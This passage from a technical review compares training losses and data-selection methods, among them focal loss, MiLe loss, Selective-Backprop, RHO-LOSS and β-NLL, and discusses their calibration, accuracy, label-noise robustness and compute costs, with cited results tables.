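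The wider results follow the same pattern. Across eleven combinations of dataset and network, focal loss had the lower calibration error in ten before temperature scaling and in all eleven after it, though the margin after scaling ranged from 0.02 to 3.7 points. The exception before scaling was a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, where a fixed γ = 3 raised calibration error from 7.4 to 16.1. Sharpening the predictions corrected this best, which means the model had become under-confident. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Learning*, trace this kind of failure to regularising every example in the same way, which can leave a model under-confident on easy examples and still over-confident on outliers.

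*Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (2024) explains why focal loss and temperature scaling have overlapping effects. In the two-class case, training with focal loss is equivalent to passing the network's outputs through a fixed layer and then applying a proper loss, which is minimised by predicting the true probabilities. The layer reshapes the probabilities much as temperature scaling does. The network's own outputs are less confident than the reshaped ones, which offsets the overconfidence of a network that has memorised its training set.

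Temperature scaling can fail when test images differ from the training data. Mukhoti and colleagues tested whether high entropy could separate CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, using a score on which 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. For one network, the score rose from 61.7 with cross-entropy to 90.8 with focal loss, and temperature scaling did not help the cross-entropy model. For a second network, the scores were 96.8 with cross-entropy and 98.3 with focal loss.

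A larger study is less favourable. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, including photographs, mammograms and tissue slides. They tested the models under realistic shifts, such as a different scanner or hospital. Once they had calibrated the models after training, no loss consistently beat cross-entropy. Without that step, entropy regularisation combined with label smoothing, which moves a little of each label's probability to the other classes, had the lowest calibration error under shift on seven of the eight tasks. Focal loss is thus a reasonable choice when nobody can recalibrate the model after training, but not the best one.

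### Does the accuracy gain carry over?

Roschewitz and colleagues also found no consistent differences in accuracy between the losses, even though five of their eight tasks had unequal class sizes. Ordinary class imbalance is apparently not enough to reproduce the detection result. Mukhoti and colleagues tested four networks and found that focal loss had slightly higher test error than cross-entropy for all four on CIFAR-10, but 0.1 to 1.9 points lower error for all four on CIFAR-100. On English-to-German translation, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, was 26.39 against 26.31.

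*PolyLoss* (2022) adds ε(1 − q) to the cross-entropy. Setting ε to −1 has an effect similar to focal loss with γ = 1, while a positive ε does the opposite and pushes the model towards more confident predictions. A positive ε raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large image classification benchmark, from 86.8% to 87.2%. The paper hypothesises that pretraining on a larger and imbalanced set of images had left the predictions underconfident.

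Finding names and other entities in text is a task outside vision that also has many easy negatives. *What Matters When Building Universal Multilingual Named Entity Recognition Models?* (2026) trained models for this task with a large set of possible labels. Focal loss scored 0.585 on a measure that combines precision and recall, against 0.575 for cross-entropy. The gain is small even though one would expect focal loss to help on this kind of task. The three-point gain in detection therefore looks like a fix for an extreme surplus of easy examples, and there is little reason to expect a similar gain on balanced data.

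### MiLe loss

A few common tokens make up most of a language model's training text, and they are easier to predict than the rest. Su, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MiLe Loss*, tested a 6.7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the Pile, a public collection of English text. The model's perplexity, the exponential of its average loss, was about 4 on the frequent tokens that cover 80% of the text, about 14 on the next 15%, and about 16 on the rarest 5%.

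Focal loss would put more weight on the poorly predicted tokens, but Su and colleagues object that text often has several valid next words. After "I like playing", the next word could be "basketball", "football" or "golf". The target gets a low probability because the others are also right, and focal loss treats it as hard. Their loss uses the entropy of the whole prediction:

ℓ = −(1 + H)^γ log q

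With γ = 1, the weight ranges from 1, when the model puts all its probability on one token, to 1 + log N, when it spreads its probability evenly over all N tokens. The maximum is 11.4 for the 32,000-token vocabulary they used.

Suppose five sports share the probability equally. Focal loss with γ = 1 gives the target a weight of 0.8, close to its maximum of 1. MiLe gives it 2.6, far below its maximum. That supports the argument for entropy, but MiLe still gives the five-way split more weight than a fully confident prediction, even if the model has nothing left to learn there. MiLe also varies the weights much less. Compared with a token at q = 0.99, the five-way split gets 80 times the weight under focal loss and about 2.5 times under MiLe. Some of the difference between the two losses may come from this milder weighting rather than from the use of entropy. MiLe's minimum weight of 1 also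 helps by preserving the ordinary gradient when a confident prediction conflicts with the target.

Su and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, then continued training the largest to 200 billion with cross-entropy and with MiLe. The table gives average accuracy on eight commonsense reasoning benchmarks, with five solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | MiLe |
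|---|---|---|---|
| 468 million parameters | 47.68 | 48.51 | 48.92 |
| 1.2 billion | 51.83 | 52.82 | 52.70 |
| 6.7 billion | 58.66 | 58.52 | 59.68 |
| 6.7 billion, 200 billion tokens | 61.75 | – | 63.08 |

MiLe beat cross-entropy in every row, by about one point. At 1.2 billion parameters, focal loss beat MiLe, but only because of BoolQ, a yes-or-no question benchmark. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, about half of MiLe's gain came from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

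Results on factual questions were mixed. Without solved examples, accuracy rose from 17.1% to 20.6% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA but fell from 5.2% to 5.0% on WebQuestions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the scores were 29.4% and 29.7%, both close to the 25% expected from guessing. With longer training, the gain grew from 1.0 to 1.3 points with five solved examples but shrank from 0.7 to 0.3 with one, so the results only partly support Su and colleagues' conclusion that longer training increases the benefit. They report a single score for each setting, with no spread over random seeds, so a one-point gain is promising but uncertain.

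The perplexity results show that the improvement came from rarer tokens. With γ = 1, overall perplexity on held-out text was slightly worse than with cross-entropy, at 5.492 against 5.473. It rose very little on frequent tokens and fell clearly on the two rarer groups, and the benchmarks suggest that this shift helped overall. A stronger weight was harmful, with γ = 5 raising perplexity to 6.317. The gain probably comes from correcting the imbalance between frequent and rare tokens, but the method is still useful because all natural text has this imbalance.

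Noise could undo that gain. Su and colleagues acknowledge that MiLe would give garbled text more weight, and they leave the problem to later research. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) objects that MiLe may also favour tokens that are merely ambiguous, which stay hard throughout training. Token selection with a reference model tries to avoid this problem. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) instead weights each token by fixed corpus statistics, which favour words common in one document and rare elsewhere. These weights don't depend on the model's uncertainty, but a garbled string repeated throughout a single document would still get a high weight.

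## Picking hard examples from noisy data

Focal loss and MiLe loss compute a gradient for every prediction and then rescale it, so they save no computation. Other methods skip the gradient for most of the examples the network already predicts well, which should make training faster. These methods share a problem that Su and colleagues left open for MiLe. When some labels are wrong, the highest-loss examples are often mistakes in the data.

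### Selective-Backprop

A training step has two parts. The forward pass computes the predictions and the loss, and the backward pass computes the gradient, which takes about twice as long. Jiang, Wong and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers*, use the forward pass to decide which examples get a backward pass. Their method, Selective-Backprop, has four steps:

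1. Run a forward pass on a batch and record the loss of each example.
2. Find where each loss falls among the most recent losses, as a percentile between 0 and 1.
3. Keep the example with a probability equal to that percentile raised to the power β.
4. When the kept examples fill a batch, run an ordinary training step on them.

With β = 2, an example at the 90th percentile has an 81% chance of getting a backward pass, and one at the 20th percentile has a 4% chance. On average the method keeps 1/(β + 1) of the examples, or a third at β = 2. An epoch takes about two-thirds of the usual compute, with a third going to the forward passes used to choose the examples and a third to training on the kept ones.

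Jiang and colleagues measured how long a network took to come within 20% of conventional training's final error. Selective-Backprop was 1.2 times as fast as conventional training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 3.4 times as fast on SVHN, a set of about 600,000 photographs of house-number digits. They attribute the larger speedup on SVHN to redundancy, since it has far more images per class. Reusing each loss for three epochs cut the time by another 26% on average.

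Selective-Backprop's gains early in training came from hard images. After ten epochs, Jiang and colleagues ranked the test images by the probability the network gave to the correct label. Around the 20th percentile, the network got 29% of images right with Selective-Backprop and 3% with conventional training. Stricter selection sped up learning but raised the final error, by up to 0.92 points on CIFAR-10 when the method kept 20% of the examples and by up to 2.54 points on CIFAR-100 when it kept 25%. When training ran for a very long time, the conventional method reached the lowest error.

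Jiang and colleagues also randomised the labels of 1%, 10% and 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Selective-Backprop was still faster than conventional training in all three cases, and its final accuracy was comparable at 1% and 10%. At 20%, the network overfitted the wrong labels and ended with a higher test error.

### Why high loss attracts wrong labels

A simple calculation suggests why the damage appeared at 20%. Suppose the network has learned to classify the images but has not yet memorised the wrong labels. The mislabelled images then have the highest losses of all. If they make up a fraction f of the data, their share of the kept examples is

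1 − (1 − f)^(β+1)

With β = 2, wrong labels take up 3% of the backward passes when f is 1%, 27% when f is 10%, and 49% when f is 20%. These figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because a real network memorises some wrong labels during training, which lowers their loss.

Stricter selection is more vulnerable to label noise. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) tested a rule that draws 320 examples and trains on the 32 with the highest loss. If 10% of the labels are corrupted, each draw contains about 32 corrupted examples. A network that had learned the task well would give these the highest loss, so it would train on almost nothing else. On CIFAR-10 with 10% label noise, training with this rule ended at 28% accuracy, compared with 85% for random selection.

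An entropy rule doesn't use the label, so it would skip a clear photograph of a cat labelled "truck" once the network recognises cats. It favours ambiguous inputs. Mindermann and colleagues tested two such cases on handwritten digits. In one, they changed half the labels of easily confused digits, such as 2 and 5. In the other, they used generated digits with more than one plausible reading. Selecting by loss or gradient length did worse in both. More training can't remove the uncertainty about these images, so an entropy rule would keep selecting them too.

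Mindermann and colleagues also tried picking the highest-entropy images once, before training. This reached 55% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10, compared with 87% for random selection, and 18% on CIFAR-100, compared with 54%. Ambiguity probably explains only part of the gap, because a network trained on one fixed subset also sees less variety.

Repeated passes over the data can make the problem worse. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) counted how often each training image was used on CIFAR-100 with 20% wrong labels. The loss-driven methods kept selecting noisy images whose loss stayed high.

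Researchers who work on noisy labels often keep low-loss examples rather than high-loss ones, because the low-loss examples are probably labelled correctly. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) recovers correctly labelled images that such methods reject for having a high loss. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) finds that loss identifies clean examples well only early in training.

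### RHO-LOSS

To tell a hard example from a wrong one, Mindermann and colleagues compare its loss with a second loss value. They start from the question of which example, if the network trained on it, would most reduce the loss on a held-out set. Training on every candidate to find out would be far too expensive, but Bayes' rule gives a shortcut. Let D be the data the model has trained on so far, V the labels of the held-out set, and y the label of the candidate. Then

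log p(V | D, y) = log p(V | D) + log p(y | D, V) − log p(y | D)

The term log p(V | D) is the same for every candidate, so only the other two matter. Each is the negative of a loss, which gives

score = (loss under the current model) − (loss under a model that has also learned the held-out set)

The second loss estimates how much loss would remain on an example after a model had learned the task from other data. Mindermann and colleagues call it the irreducible holdout loss, and they call the method RHO-LOSS, for reducible holdout loss.

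Computing the score exactly still takes too much computation, so the method trains one small network on the held-out set alone and stores its loss on every training example before the main run starts. The resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.51 with those from the most faithful version that could be computed. On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, the main network reached 88.6% accuracy when the small network was kept fixed, against 86.1% when the small network also trained on the selected examples. Those examples are selected for the main network, and training on them made the small one less accurate.

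The table works through four invented images. The probabilities are those that each network gives to the image's label.

| Image | Current network | Loss | Small network | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable, not yet learned | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.39 |
| Already learned | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| Mislabelled | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.00 |
| Outlier unlike the other images | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.08 | 2.53 | 0.47 |

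Selecting by loss would choose the mislabelled image first, then the outlier, whereas RHO-LOSS chooses the learnable image. The outlier scores low because the held-out set has few images like it, so the small network has not learned to classify it either. Such images are also rare at test time, so learning them improves average accuracy less.

The score can favour a mislabelled image if the current network becomes much more confident than the small one, because it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the small network's probability for the label to the current network's. If the small network gave the wrong label a probability of 0.01 and the current network gave it 0.001, the mislabelled image would score 2.30 and rank first. In the experiments, RHO-LOSS still picked fewer mislabelled images than the loss rule did, even with a small network that was much less accurate than the main one.

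### Results with and without label noise

Each rule in the next table chose one in ten examples, which for CIFAR meant 32 out of 320. CINIC-10 is a set of small photographs, larger than CIFAR, and Clothing-1M has over a million clothing images with labels taken from the web. "Noise" means Mindermann and colleagues changed 10% of the labels at random. The figures are final test accuracy in per cent.

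| Dataset | Random | Highest loss | Lowest irreducible loss | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87 | 90 | 60 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 85 | 28 | 62 | 91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54 | 42 | 43 | 61 |
| CIFAR-100, noise | 50 | 4 | 43 | 60 |
| CINIC-10 | 80 | 36 | 60 | 83 |
| CINIC-10, noise | 78 | 16 | 64 | 82 |
| Clothing-1M | 70 | 65 | 48 | 72 |

Label noise lowered RHO-LOSS's performance by at most one point, while the loss rule's performance dropped sharply. The loss rule also did badly on clean CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, so label noise is not its only problem at this level of selectivity.

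The column for lowest irreducible loss is a control that keeps the examples the small network finds easiest. This filters out noisy labels but does not avoid examples the main network has already learned. *Prioritized training on points that are learnable* (Mindermann, Razzak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier workshop version, found that this did not improve test accuracy over random selection, and in the later experiments it was clearly worse. However, the control kept only the easiest tenth of examples, and most of the others also had correct labels, so a less strict filter might have done better.

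On Clothing-1M, RHO-LOSS needed 18 times fewer training steps than random selection, averaged over several network designs. It saved less computation because each step needs many extra forward passes. With a ResNet-50, Mindermann and colleagues counted 2.7 times fewer arithmetic operations to match the best accuracy of random selection, including the operations used to train the small network. The small network was trained on only a tenth of the data and reached 62% accuracy.

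In the CIFAR experiments above, every method trained on half of the data because the other half was held out. In a further test, two small networks each trained on a different half and scored the examples in the other, so the main network could train on all of the data. The final accuracies were then closer, at 92.2% against 90.8% on CIFAR-10 and 68.1% against 67.8% on CIFAR-100. RHO-LOSS still reached 90% on CIFAR-10 in 47 epochs instead of 177, so with enough data and time, its advantage is mostly faster training.

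RHO-LOSS can also lower error on some groups while raising it on others. Mindermann and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-100 in which 20 classes supplied 80% of the images. High-loss selection picked the rare classes more often than random selection did, while RHO-LOSS picked them somewhat less often than random selection. Picking fewer rare-class examples helps average accuracy when the test data have the same imbalance, but Mindermann and colleagues warn that it could harm performance on minority groups.

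### Questions that a model cannot learn to answer

Active learning methods choose examples before anyone has labelled them, so they cannot rank them by loss. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight such methods on visual question answering, where a model answers written questions about pictures. Some chose the questions with the highest entropy or the least confident answer. One, called BALD, chose questions on which versions of the model with different dropout patterns disagreed, which is meant to find reducible uncertainty. Others chose a varied set of questions. Across five models and four datasets, none reliably beat choosing questions at random, and some did worse.

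To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained on the whole pool and tracked the probability the model gave each correct answer from epoch to epoch. For 25–30% of the examples, this probability stayed low, so the model never learned them. Few of these were labelling errors. Some required reading text in the picture, such as the first word on a car, or knowing what a symbol stands for. Others were underspecified, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf holds several things. The active learning methods chose these hard questions first and moved to easier ones only when few hard ones were left.

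Karamcheti and colleagues then removed the hardest examples from the pool and reran the methods. With half of the pool gone, the active learning methods were two to three times as sample-efficient as random selection, meaning they needed far fewer labelled examples to reach the same accuracy. The improvement was smaller when they removed 25%, and smaller still at 10%. This supports their diagnosis but is not a practical fix, because they needed labels for the whole pool to find the hard examples. Models that could read text might also learn to answer some of these questions, so part of this uncertainty may be irreducible only for the models they tested.

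### Fair budgets

The speed-ups from Selective-Backprop depend on how one measures time. Training usually starts with a high learning rate and lowers it on a schedule, and a network reaches its best accuracy only near the end. Jiang and colleagues set their schedule in epochs. Selective-Backprop finishes each epoch faster, so it reaches the low learning rates while conventional training may still be partway through its schedule. Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, found this kind of unfair comparison in several papers on efficient training, including the one on Selective-Backprop. They instead gave every method the same amount of time and made each schedule finish when that time ran out.

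They trained a BERT-style model with 120 million parameters from scratch on C4, a large collection of web pages. Training ran for 6, 12 or 24 hours on one graphics processor, with all times converted to a single reference machine. After 24 hours, both selection methods had a higher validation loss than ordinary training, by several times the reported spread of 0.01 to 0.02. Neither method helped on two other text collections in 12-hour runs.

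Selecting examples takes time. For the same number of updates, Selective-Backprop took about 1.7 times as long as the baseline, and RHO-LOSS took 5.3 times as long when it chose one candidate in ten. Kaddour and colleagues therefore repeated the 12-hour C4 run without counting selection time, so that every method made the same number of updates. They scored the models after fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

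| Measure | Baseline | Selective-Backprop | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after 24 hours, selection costs counted | 2.10 | 2.18 | 2.16 |
| Loss after 12 hours, selection free | 2.21 | 2.23 | 2.19 |
| GLUE score after 12 hours, selection free | 77.8 | 77.9 | 77.2 |

Even when the compute used for selection was not counted, RHO-LOSS improved the loss by only 0.02 and did slightly worse on GLUE. In the tuning runs, the mildest setting tried worked best for both methods, and results got worse as selection became stricter.

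One possible reason is that each example in this test was a sequence of 128 tokens. Its loss is an average over easy and hard predictions, so sequences probably vary less than images do. Rho-1 applies the same difference of losses to individual tokens.

Mindermann and colleagues anticipated the objection about extra computation and designed RHO-LOSS for organisations with spare machines. Splitting gradient computation across more machines eventually stops saving time, but extra machines can still speed up the forward passes needed for selection. Choosing one example in ten adds forward passes equivalent to about 3.3 training steps, and low-precision hardware can run them faster. Many runs can also share one small network, as the 40 runs in their main Clothing-1M comparison did.

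The free-selection run largely undercuts this defence for C4, since it shows what RHO-LOSS would gain if spare machines did all the selecting. But it doesn't apply to the Clothing-1M result, where RHO-LOSS used less computation in total. Clothing-1M has many wrong labels and near-duplicates, the conditions that suit RHO-LOSS best. Kaddour and colleagues also say their findings may not hold for much longer runs.

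### The comparison with random selection

Jiang and colleagues compared Selective-Backprop with training on every example and with another selection method, but not with randomly keeping the same share of examples. Balles, Archambeau and Zappella added that baseline in *A Negative Result on Gradient Matching for Selective Backprop* (2023). They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and a low-resolution version of ImageNet, and fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews. When every method kept the same share of each batch, selecting by loss did not consistently beat random selection at any of the shares they tried.

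The paper's own method, which chose the weighted subset whose gradient best matched the average gradient of the whole batch, did no better against random selection, although it usually matched or beat loss-based selection. With 10% wrong labels, loss-based selection got much worse. Tuning the learning rate separately for each method, in case the shared schedule had favoured one, gave similar results.

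Jiang and colleagues found that, after the first epoch, the gradient from high-loss examples pointed closer to the full-batch gradient than the gradient from a random subset did. Balles and colleagues measured the squared distance to the gradient of the whole dataset and found that loss-based selection was further away than random selection. These results seem to conflict, but both can be true because high-loss examples have large gradients, so their average can point in roughly the right direction and still be too long. Balles and colleagues also measured at random initialisation, before the stage at which Jiang and colleagues saw an advantage.

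Much of the original speed-up may therefore come from doing fewer backward passes, which random selection does just as well. This applies more to Selective-Backprop than to RHO-LOSS, because Mindermann and colleagues compared RHO-LOSS with random selection at an equal number of steps.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) models each example's gradient as a shared signal plus noise, and proves that selecting a subset of a batch helps only if the amount of noise differs between examples. The less noisy half of a batch, with the best weights, beats the whole batch when its average signal-to-noise ratio is more than twice the harmonic mean of all the ratios. For example, if four examples have ratios of 4, 4, 1 and 1, the better half averages 4 and the harmonic mean is 1.6. The average is 2.5 times the harmonic mean, so the half wins. In real fine-tuning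 batches, the measured multiple was between 2 and 6. This analysis favours keeping the *least* noisy examples, which is close to the opposite of picking by high loss.

*OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) studies selection during language-model pretraining. It scores each candidate by how well its update would reduce the loss on validation data, with a penalty for candidates that resemble those already chosen. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected gain per step is the spread of the scores multiplied by a number that depends only on the share kept. This number is 0.80 when half are kept and about 1.75 when a tenth are kept. Scoring ten candidates per example kept, instead of two, therefore takes five times as much scoring for roughly twice the gain. The theory puts the best ratio at two candidates per example kept, which also worked best for RHO-LOSS in the tests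 by Kaddour and colleagues. Fan and colleagues measured gains that closely matched the formula on models of 124 million and 720 million parameters.

Accounting for the compute used in selection remains a problem for scores that need more of it. *When Data Selection Pays for Itself* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a selector beats random selection when both get 100 units of training, but choosing its data takes another 20 units. If the total budget is 100 units, the selector has only 80 left for training, and random selection may do better. The paper cites a 2025 comparison by Yin and Rush in which low-compute scores based on word statistics or embeddings did best at small and medium budgets. Scores based on a model's loss were worthwhile only when the model being trained was about five times as large as the model doing the scoring. For scores based on gradients,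 the factor was about ten.

Luo and colleagues also report a success with MATES, which trains a small helper model to predict how useful each example will be. With 43% of the computation, including selection, it matched a one-billion-parameter model trained on randomly selected data. MATES does not select by uncertainty, so this result supports data selection in general more than it supports focusing on hard examples.

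Other fixed-budget results are mixed. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) compared its selection method with random sampling on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at four computing budgets. The method was more accurate at every budget, reaching 93.6% against 87.2% at the largest. Random sampling stayed near 87% even with ten times the computation, which is low for such an easy task, so the baseline may have been weak.

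*Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) avoids the main drawback of RHO-LOSS for language models, which is having to train a separate reference model. It instead estimates the held-out loss with in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. However, selecting fine-tuning data may only beat random sampling when few examples are selected. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) compared random sampling with versions of LESS, which picks examples whose gradients align with those of the target task. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, the gap shrank as more examples were selected, until the two performed about the same.

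## Regression that discounts its uncertain points

When a network predicts a number instead of a class, standard practice often gives uncertain predictions less weight. Examples include estimating the distance from the camera to each point in a photograph and forecasting tomorrow's electricity price. The simplest loss for these tasks, squared error, weights all examples equally. To also estimate how reliable each prediction is, practitioners add a second output that predicts a variance and train both outputs together. Examples with higher predicted variance then get less weight.

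### Dividing by the variance

Suppose the network predicts a mean μ and a variance σ² for an input whose true value is y. Taking minus the logarithm of the Gaussian density and dropping a constant gives the Gaussian negative log-likelihood:

ℓ = (y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ²

Its gradients with respect to the two outputs are

∂ℓ/∂μ = (μ − y)/σ²

∂ℓ/∂σ² = (σ² − (y − μ)²)/(2σ⁴)

The gradient with respect to the predicted mean is the ordinary squared-error gradient divided by the predicted variance. The gradient with respect to the variance is zero when the variance equals the squared error, so the network can learn the variance without labels for it. Since the network predicts the variance from the input alone, the variance tends towards the average squared error on similar inputs.

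In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) describe learned loss attenuation, in which a network can reduce the influence of a noisy example by predicting a high variance for it. The log σ² term in the loss penalises high variance, so the network cannot do this for every example. In depth estimation, one would expect high variance for a featureless wall and low variance for a richly textured scene. Kendall and Gal report gains of 1–3% over baselines from reducing the effect of noisy data.

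There is a strong statistical case for discounting uncertain points when their variances are right. Suppose two instruments measure the same quantity, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with 10. A plain average of the two readings has a standard deviation of 5.0. Weighting each reading by the inverse of its variance gives 0.995, slightly better than the good instrument alone. But if someone mixes up the two variances, the weighted average has a standard deviation of 9.9, about twice that of the plain average.

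In multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, "uncertainty weighting" also means dividing by estimated noise. *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* (2017) learns one noise level per task instead of one per example. This balances losses measured in different units. For example, switching depth from metres to centimetres multiplies both the squared error and the fitted variance by 10,000, so their ratio stays the same. The final weights were 43 for labelling pixels, 1 for depth and 0.16 for separating individual objects. The network reached 63.4% accuracy on the labelling task, against 59.4% for a network trained on that task alone.

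### How a bad fit sustains itself

The predicted variance measures the network's errors, whatever their cause. For example, an easy point might have an error of 0.2 and a hard point an error of 2, with both variances starting at 1.

| Stage | Point | Error | Variance | Size of the gradient on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Easy | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Start | Hard | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Variances have adjusted | Easy | 0.2 | 0.04 | 5 |
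| Variances have adjusted | Hard | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Easy point has improved | Easy | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 50 |
| Easy point has improved | Hard | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

At first the hard point has ten times the gradient of the easy one, as it would under squared error. Once the variances match the squared errors, the easy point has ten times the gradient of the hard one, rising to a hundred times as the easy point improves further. Both points share the network's parameters, so most of each update now goes to fitting the easy point. The hard point's loss has fallen from 2 to 1.19, although its prediction has not improved.

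*Beyond Homoscedasticity* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the variance converges to the squared error if the mean stays fixed. At that value, the gradient on the mean has size 1/|y − μ|, so the worst predictions get the weakest correction.

A classifier trained with cross-entropy cannot discount uncertain points this way, because the same logits determine both its answer and its confidence. It can become less sure of a wrong answer only by moving probability to other options. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, make a related point about Gaussian regression, where the predicted uncertainty depends only on the variance output.

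Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, showed that a network trained with the Gaussian loss can fit even a simple problem badly. They trained a small network on 1,000 points along a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.4 and little noise (standard deviation 0.01). With squared error, the network reached the best possible fit within 100,000 updates, but with the Gaussian loss it still fitted most of the wave poorly after 10 million.

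The network first learned roughly the best straight line through the wave and raised the variance to match. This state is stable because errors above and below the line push the mean in opposite directions and cancel. Eventually the network began to fit the wave at one end, and the variance there shrank. By a rough calculation, the variance is about 0.08 where the prediction is still a flat line and 0.0001 where the fit is as good as the noise allows, so each unit of error counts 800 times as much in the fitted part. Seitzer and colleagues express the weights as the chance of sampling each point, which fell from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000 in the badly fitted region.

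None of the optimiser settings tested brought the root mean squared error (RMSE) below 0.1, ten times the best possible value. The true curve still minimises the Gaussian loss, but the weight makes training very slow to reach it. The entropy weight has the same effect on a confidently wrong classifier.

### Giving back part of the weight

The remedy of Seitzer and colleagues, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by the predicted variance raised to a power β between 0 and 1:

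ℓ = [σ^(2β)] × ((y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ²)

The square brackets mean that training treats the factor as a constant in the backward pass, so the gradient on the mean is (μ − y)/σ^(2−2β). Setting β = 0 gives the gradient of the Gaussian loss, and β = 1 gives the squared-error gradient while the network still learns a variance. At β = 0.5, the gradient is the error divided by the standard deviation. For the easy and hard points in the middle stage of the table, the gradients are 5 and 0.5 at β = 0; 1 and 1 at β = 0.5; and 0.2 and 2 at β = 1.

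The factor must be held fixed during differentiation. Otherwise, with β = 1, it would cancel the variance in the denominator, leaving ½(y − μ)² + ½σ² log σ², and the predicted variance would settle at 0.37 for every input, whatever the error. The weighted loss is also a poor measure of training progress, so Seitzer and colleagues recommend monitoring the ordinary likelihood instead.

They tested the method on tabular datasets, on predicting how objects move, and on estimating depth from photographs. The table gives the RMSE on test data, where lower is better.

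| Task | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (768 examples) | 2.25 | 1.12 | 1.54 | 0.92 |
| Yacht (308 examples) | 1.22 | 2.35 | 2.08 | 0.78 |
| Sliding object | 0.0192 | 0.0064 | 0.0074 | 0.0068 |
| Robot arm moving an object | 0.00163 | 0.00096 | 0.00102 | 0.00103 |
| Depth from photographs | 0.3854 | 0.3789 | 0.3845 | 0.3776 |

β-NLL with β = 0.5 was more accurate than the Gaussian loss on every task except the very small yacht dataset. It rarely beat squared error, though. On twelve tabular datasets, squared error was the best method or statistically tied with it every time, while the Gaussian loss was on five, β = 0.5 on seven and β = 1 on nine. So for accuracy alone, β-NLL mostly repairs damage that the Gaussian loss caused. Its advantage over squared error is that it also gives a variance.

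β-NLL does not always improve the predicted variance. On depth estimation, the log-likelihood fell from −4.52 to −7.50 with β = 0.5. Losses based on Student's t-distribution, which allow for uncertainty about the variance, generally gave better likelihoods than β-NLL.

On the sliding-object task, the network trained with the Gaussian loss fitted the easy movements very accurately and assigned a high variance to a long tail of difficult ones, which the loss therefore gave less weight. Seitzer and colleagues found that these difficult movements were the most important to predict, because they captured the non-trivial physical interactions. These cases had little noise, so the high variance reflected what the network had failed to learn.

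### Fitting every point, or calling it all noise

A second problem comes from the flexibility of modern networks, and changing the weights does not solve it. If the mean passes exactly through a training point, the error there is zero and the loss is ½ log σ², which falls without limit as the variance shrinks. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, show that an infinitely flexible model without regularisation has no valid solution. The gradient on the mean vanishes only if μ = y, and the gradient on the variance vanishes only if σ² = (y − μ)², so both vanish only if the variance is zero.

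Regularising the mean can produce the opposite failure. Even a slight penalty on its parameters may lead the network to a flat prediction, because the variance output can explain all the remaining error as noise. Wong-Toi and colleagues varied the weight of the penalties relative to the data and the mean's share of the total penalty. The trained models changed abruptly between overfitting the mean and predicting a nearly constant one, with a limited region in between where both outputs fitted well. The pattern was similar across datasets and network sizes, and in a theory that replaces the networks with smooth functions.

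Wong-Toi and colleagues suggest searching only along a line that crosses the useful region, which cuts the search from two dimensions to one. On small datasets, the resulting models did far better than β-NLL. With targets rescaled to a variance of 1, their mean squared error was 0.11 against 15 for β-NLL on concrete strength, and 0.01 against 340 on the yacht data. On a larger power-plant dataset the two were almost equal, at 0.04 and 0.03. However, they trained β-NLL on the small datasets for 500,000 epochs, whereas Seitzer and colleagues stopped early. The search was also unreliable. On housing prices its error was 1.22, no better than one would expect from always predicting the average.

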